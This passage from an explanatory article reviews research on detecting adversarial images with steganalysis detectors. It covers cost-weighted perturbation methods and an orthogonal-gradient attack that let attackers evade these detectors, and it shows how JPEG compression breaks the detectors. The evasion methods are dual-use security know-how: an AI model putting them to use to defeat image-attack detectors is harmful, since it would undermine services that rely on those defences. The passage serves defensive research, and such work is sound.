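| C&W | 89.7% | 0.25 | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 83.2% | 0.48 | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

SRNet did well on attacks that were not in its training data. It detected 93.3% of PGD₂ pictures, even though an attack with PGD₂'s average distortion can change at most about 5% of the colour values (an original calculation). Only 5.9% of PGD₂ attacks fooled both the classifier and SRNet.

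Bonnet and colleagues could not reproduce the high detection rates that Liu, Zhang and colleagues reported for SRM. They suggest that the rates differed because their own attacks were finer or because of rounding.

### Giving each pixel a detectability cost

Steganographers avoid detection by assigning each pixel a cost, which estimates how much a change there would reveal. Bonnet and colleagues gave the attacker the same tool. In their rounding method, the total cost took the place of squared distortion. They tried three ways of setting costs:

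- **HILL** filters the picture to find where pixels are hard to predict and makes changes there cheap. Its filter is four times the prediction error that Schöttle and colleagues use for detection, so attacker and defender rely on the same calculation.
- **MiPod** estimates the variance σ² of the natural noise around each pixel and sets the cost of a change of ℓ levels at ℓ²/σ².
- **GINA** also makes changes cheaper if they go in the same direction as changes to nearby pixels or to the pixel's other colours. It divides the picture into 12 interleaved grids, four per colour, and processes them in turn. The cost of a change falls to a ninth if it matches the average direction of the changes already made around it.

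With MiPod's costs and a loss gradient g, the ideal change is −λgσ²/2, where λ is again the weight the attacker gives the loss. If σ² is 1 in the sky and 100 in foliage, the ideal change for the same gradient is 100 times as large in the foliage. The method then rounds the ideal change to one of two or four allowed whole numbers.

The table shows the results for PGD₂ against the ordinary EfficientNet. The last column is the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of pictures that SRNet missed.

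| Cost | Allowed values | Success | RMS size in levels | Caught by SCRMQ1 | Caught by SRNet | Fools classifier and SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distortion | 2 | 88.0% | 0.22 | 81.2% | 93.3% | 5.9% |
| HILL | 4 | 88.8% | 0.27 | 72.4% | 85.5% | 12.9% |
| MiPod | 4 | 88.2% | 0.29 | 72.0% | 82.6% | 15.3% |
| GINA | 2 | 88.0% | 0.43 | 5.4% | 44.2% | 49.1% |
| GINA | 4 | 88.2% | 0.60 | 3.8% | 20.7% | 69.9% |

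(The paper's text gives 69.9% for GINA with two allowed values, but the figure fits the row with four.)

The attacker avoided detection without losing any successes, but distorted the pictures more. With GINA, the perturbation became almost three times as large, though it remained invisible. SCRMQ1 then caught no more attacked pictures than it would have by flagging 5% at random.

Hiding changes in textured areas helped surprisingly little, since SRNet still detected more than 80% of the images altered with HILL and MiPod. Most of the gain came from GINA, which matches the directions of neighboring changes. If an attack raises two adjacent pixels by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same, so fewer neighbors change in opposite directions, a pattern that reveals scattered changes. This also explains why FGSM's perturbations were so much easier to detect than GINA's, though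 only slightly larger.

GINA's advantage may shrink once defenders expect it, because the detectors were trained only on FGSM images. Bonnet and colleagues leave retraining on the new attacks to future work. But the attacks might also improve, since none of the three cost methods uses any knowledge of the detector.

### An attacker who targets the detector

Liu, Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could not directly apply the usual methods to their detector, because it uses hand-made statistics and simple linear classifiers instead of a neural network. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*.

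Earlier attacks on detectors usually minimised a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's score. This can waste the perturbation budget by pushing the detector's score far below its threshold while the classifier still gives the right label. Bryniarski and colleagues instead work on one goal at a time. If the classifier doesn't yet give the wrong label they want, they take a step against the classifier, and otherwise a step against the detector. They also remove the part of each step that would affect the other goal. If a is the direction that helps most against the classifier and b is the direction in which the detector's score changes fastest, the step is

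a − ((a · b)/(b · b)) · b.

Suppose a detector measures the difference between two adjacent pixels, so b = (1, −1), and the classifier is most easily fooled along a = (3, 1). The formula gives (2, 2), which raises both pixels equally, so their difference doesn't change. GINA's bias toward matching directions has much the same effect.

Bryniarski and colleagues obtained gradients from a differentiable approximation of SPAM's whole-number counts, as in BPDA. With changes of at most 2.55 levels and a false-alarm rate of 5%, their attack produced the wrong label they had chosen and escaped detection 98.8% of the time. The best attack in the original evaluation had succeeded less than 3% of the time. With changes of up to 8 levels, the new attack always succeeded.

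The experiment tested SPAM with a small neural network instead of the original linear classifiers, and did not test SRM. The limit of 2.55 levels suggests that the attacked images had fractional pixel values, which would change when the images were saved. Still, the result refutes the argument that hand-designed statistics are safe because they have no ready-made gradient.

Most newer detectors use information other than pixel values. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses the classifier's internal activations, and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the responses of a model trained on pictures and text. Both papers include tests against attackers who know about the detector. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) goes further and trains the detector on pictures computed to evade it, as adversarial training does for classifiers.

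### False alarms in a large service

A false-alarm rate of 5% is far too high for a large service. If the service receives a million pictures a day and 100 of them are attacks, SRNet would catch about 93 attacks and flag about 50,000 ordinary pictures, so only about one alarm in 540 would be real (an original calculation). The service could raise the threshold, but the published tests don't show how many attacks it would then miss. A test on 1,000 pictures is also too small to measure a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000.

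Some recent detectors have much lower reported error rates. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes each picture with 51 statistics, mostly about its edges and its fine and coarse patterns. Its best detector was 99.75% accurate on FGSM pictures. If it misjudged unattacked pictures at the same rate of 0.25%, the service in the example would still get 2,500 false alarms a day. Accuracy was as low as 86.17% for some detectors on unfamiliar attacks, and none of the attacks was designed to evade detection.

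### When the picture has been compressed

Most unattacked pictures have been resized and compressed several times before anyone uploads them. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) show in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* that this can badly mislead an attack detector. They attacked programs that recognise deepfakes, using changes of at most 2 levels, and then tried to detect their own attacks.

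Their first method crops a picture in three ways and measures how the outputs of eight deepfake detectors change. In a pilot test it raised false alarms on fewer than 0.5% of unattacked fakes. On a competition's test pictures, the false-alarm rate depended on how strongly someone had compressed them:

| Estimated JPEG quality | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 90 or higher | 6.7% |
| 80 to 89 | 10.5% |
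| 70 to 79 | 23.0% |
| 60 to 69 | 43.1% |
| 50 to 59 | 71.7% |
| Below 50 | 87.2% |

Kim and colleagues found that JPEG compression shifted the outputs in almost the same way as an attack. A second method, based on internal activations, separated attacked pictures perfectly in a pilot with 100 pictures of each kind. After they refitted its statistics on the full collection, it caught none of the 1,002 attacked pictures.

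Their third method smooths the picture with a median filter and measures how much one deepfake detector's output changes. On uncompressed pictures, the method's AUC was between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on the type of attacked picture. After compression at quality 80, it fell to between 0.58 and 0.79, and at quality 70 or below, Kim and colleagues found no usable signal.

These methods measure how networks respond, whereas detectors such as SPAM measure the statistics of neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression probably harms such detectors at least as much, because it removes the fine patterns in which one-level changes show up. Resizing should cause similar trouble, since averaging neighbouring pixels changes the differences between them.

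A service can run the detector on an upload before its own processing damages the traces of an attack, but an attacker can compress the picture before uploading it, and many perturbations survive this. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that attacks of 2 to 8 levels on detectors of AI-generated pictures generally still worked after JPEG compression or blurring, although light compression weakened them slightly. The attacker can therefore choose compression strong enough to hide the traces and compute a perturbation that still fools the classifier afterwards.
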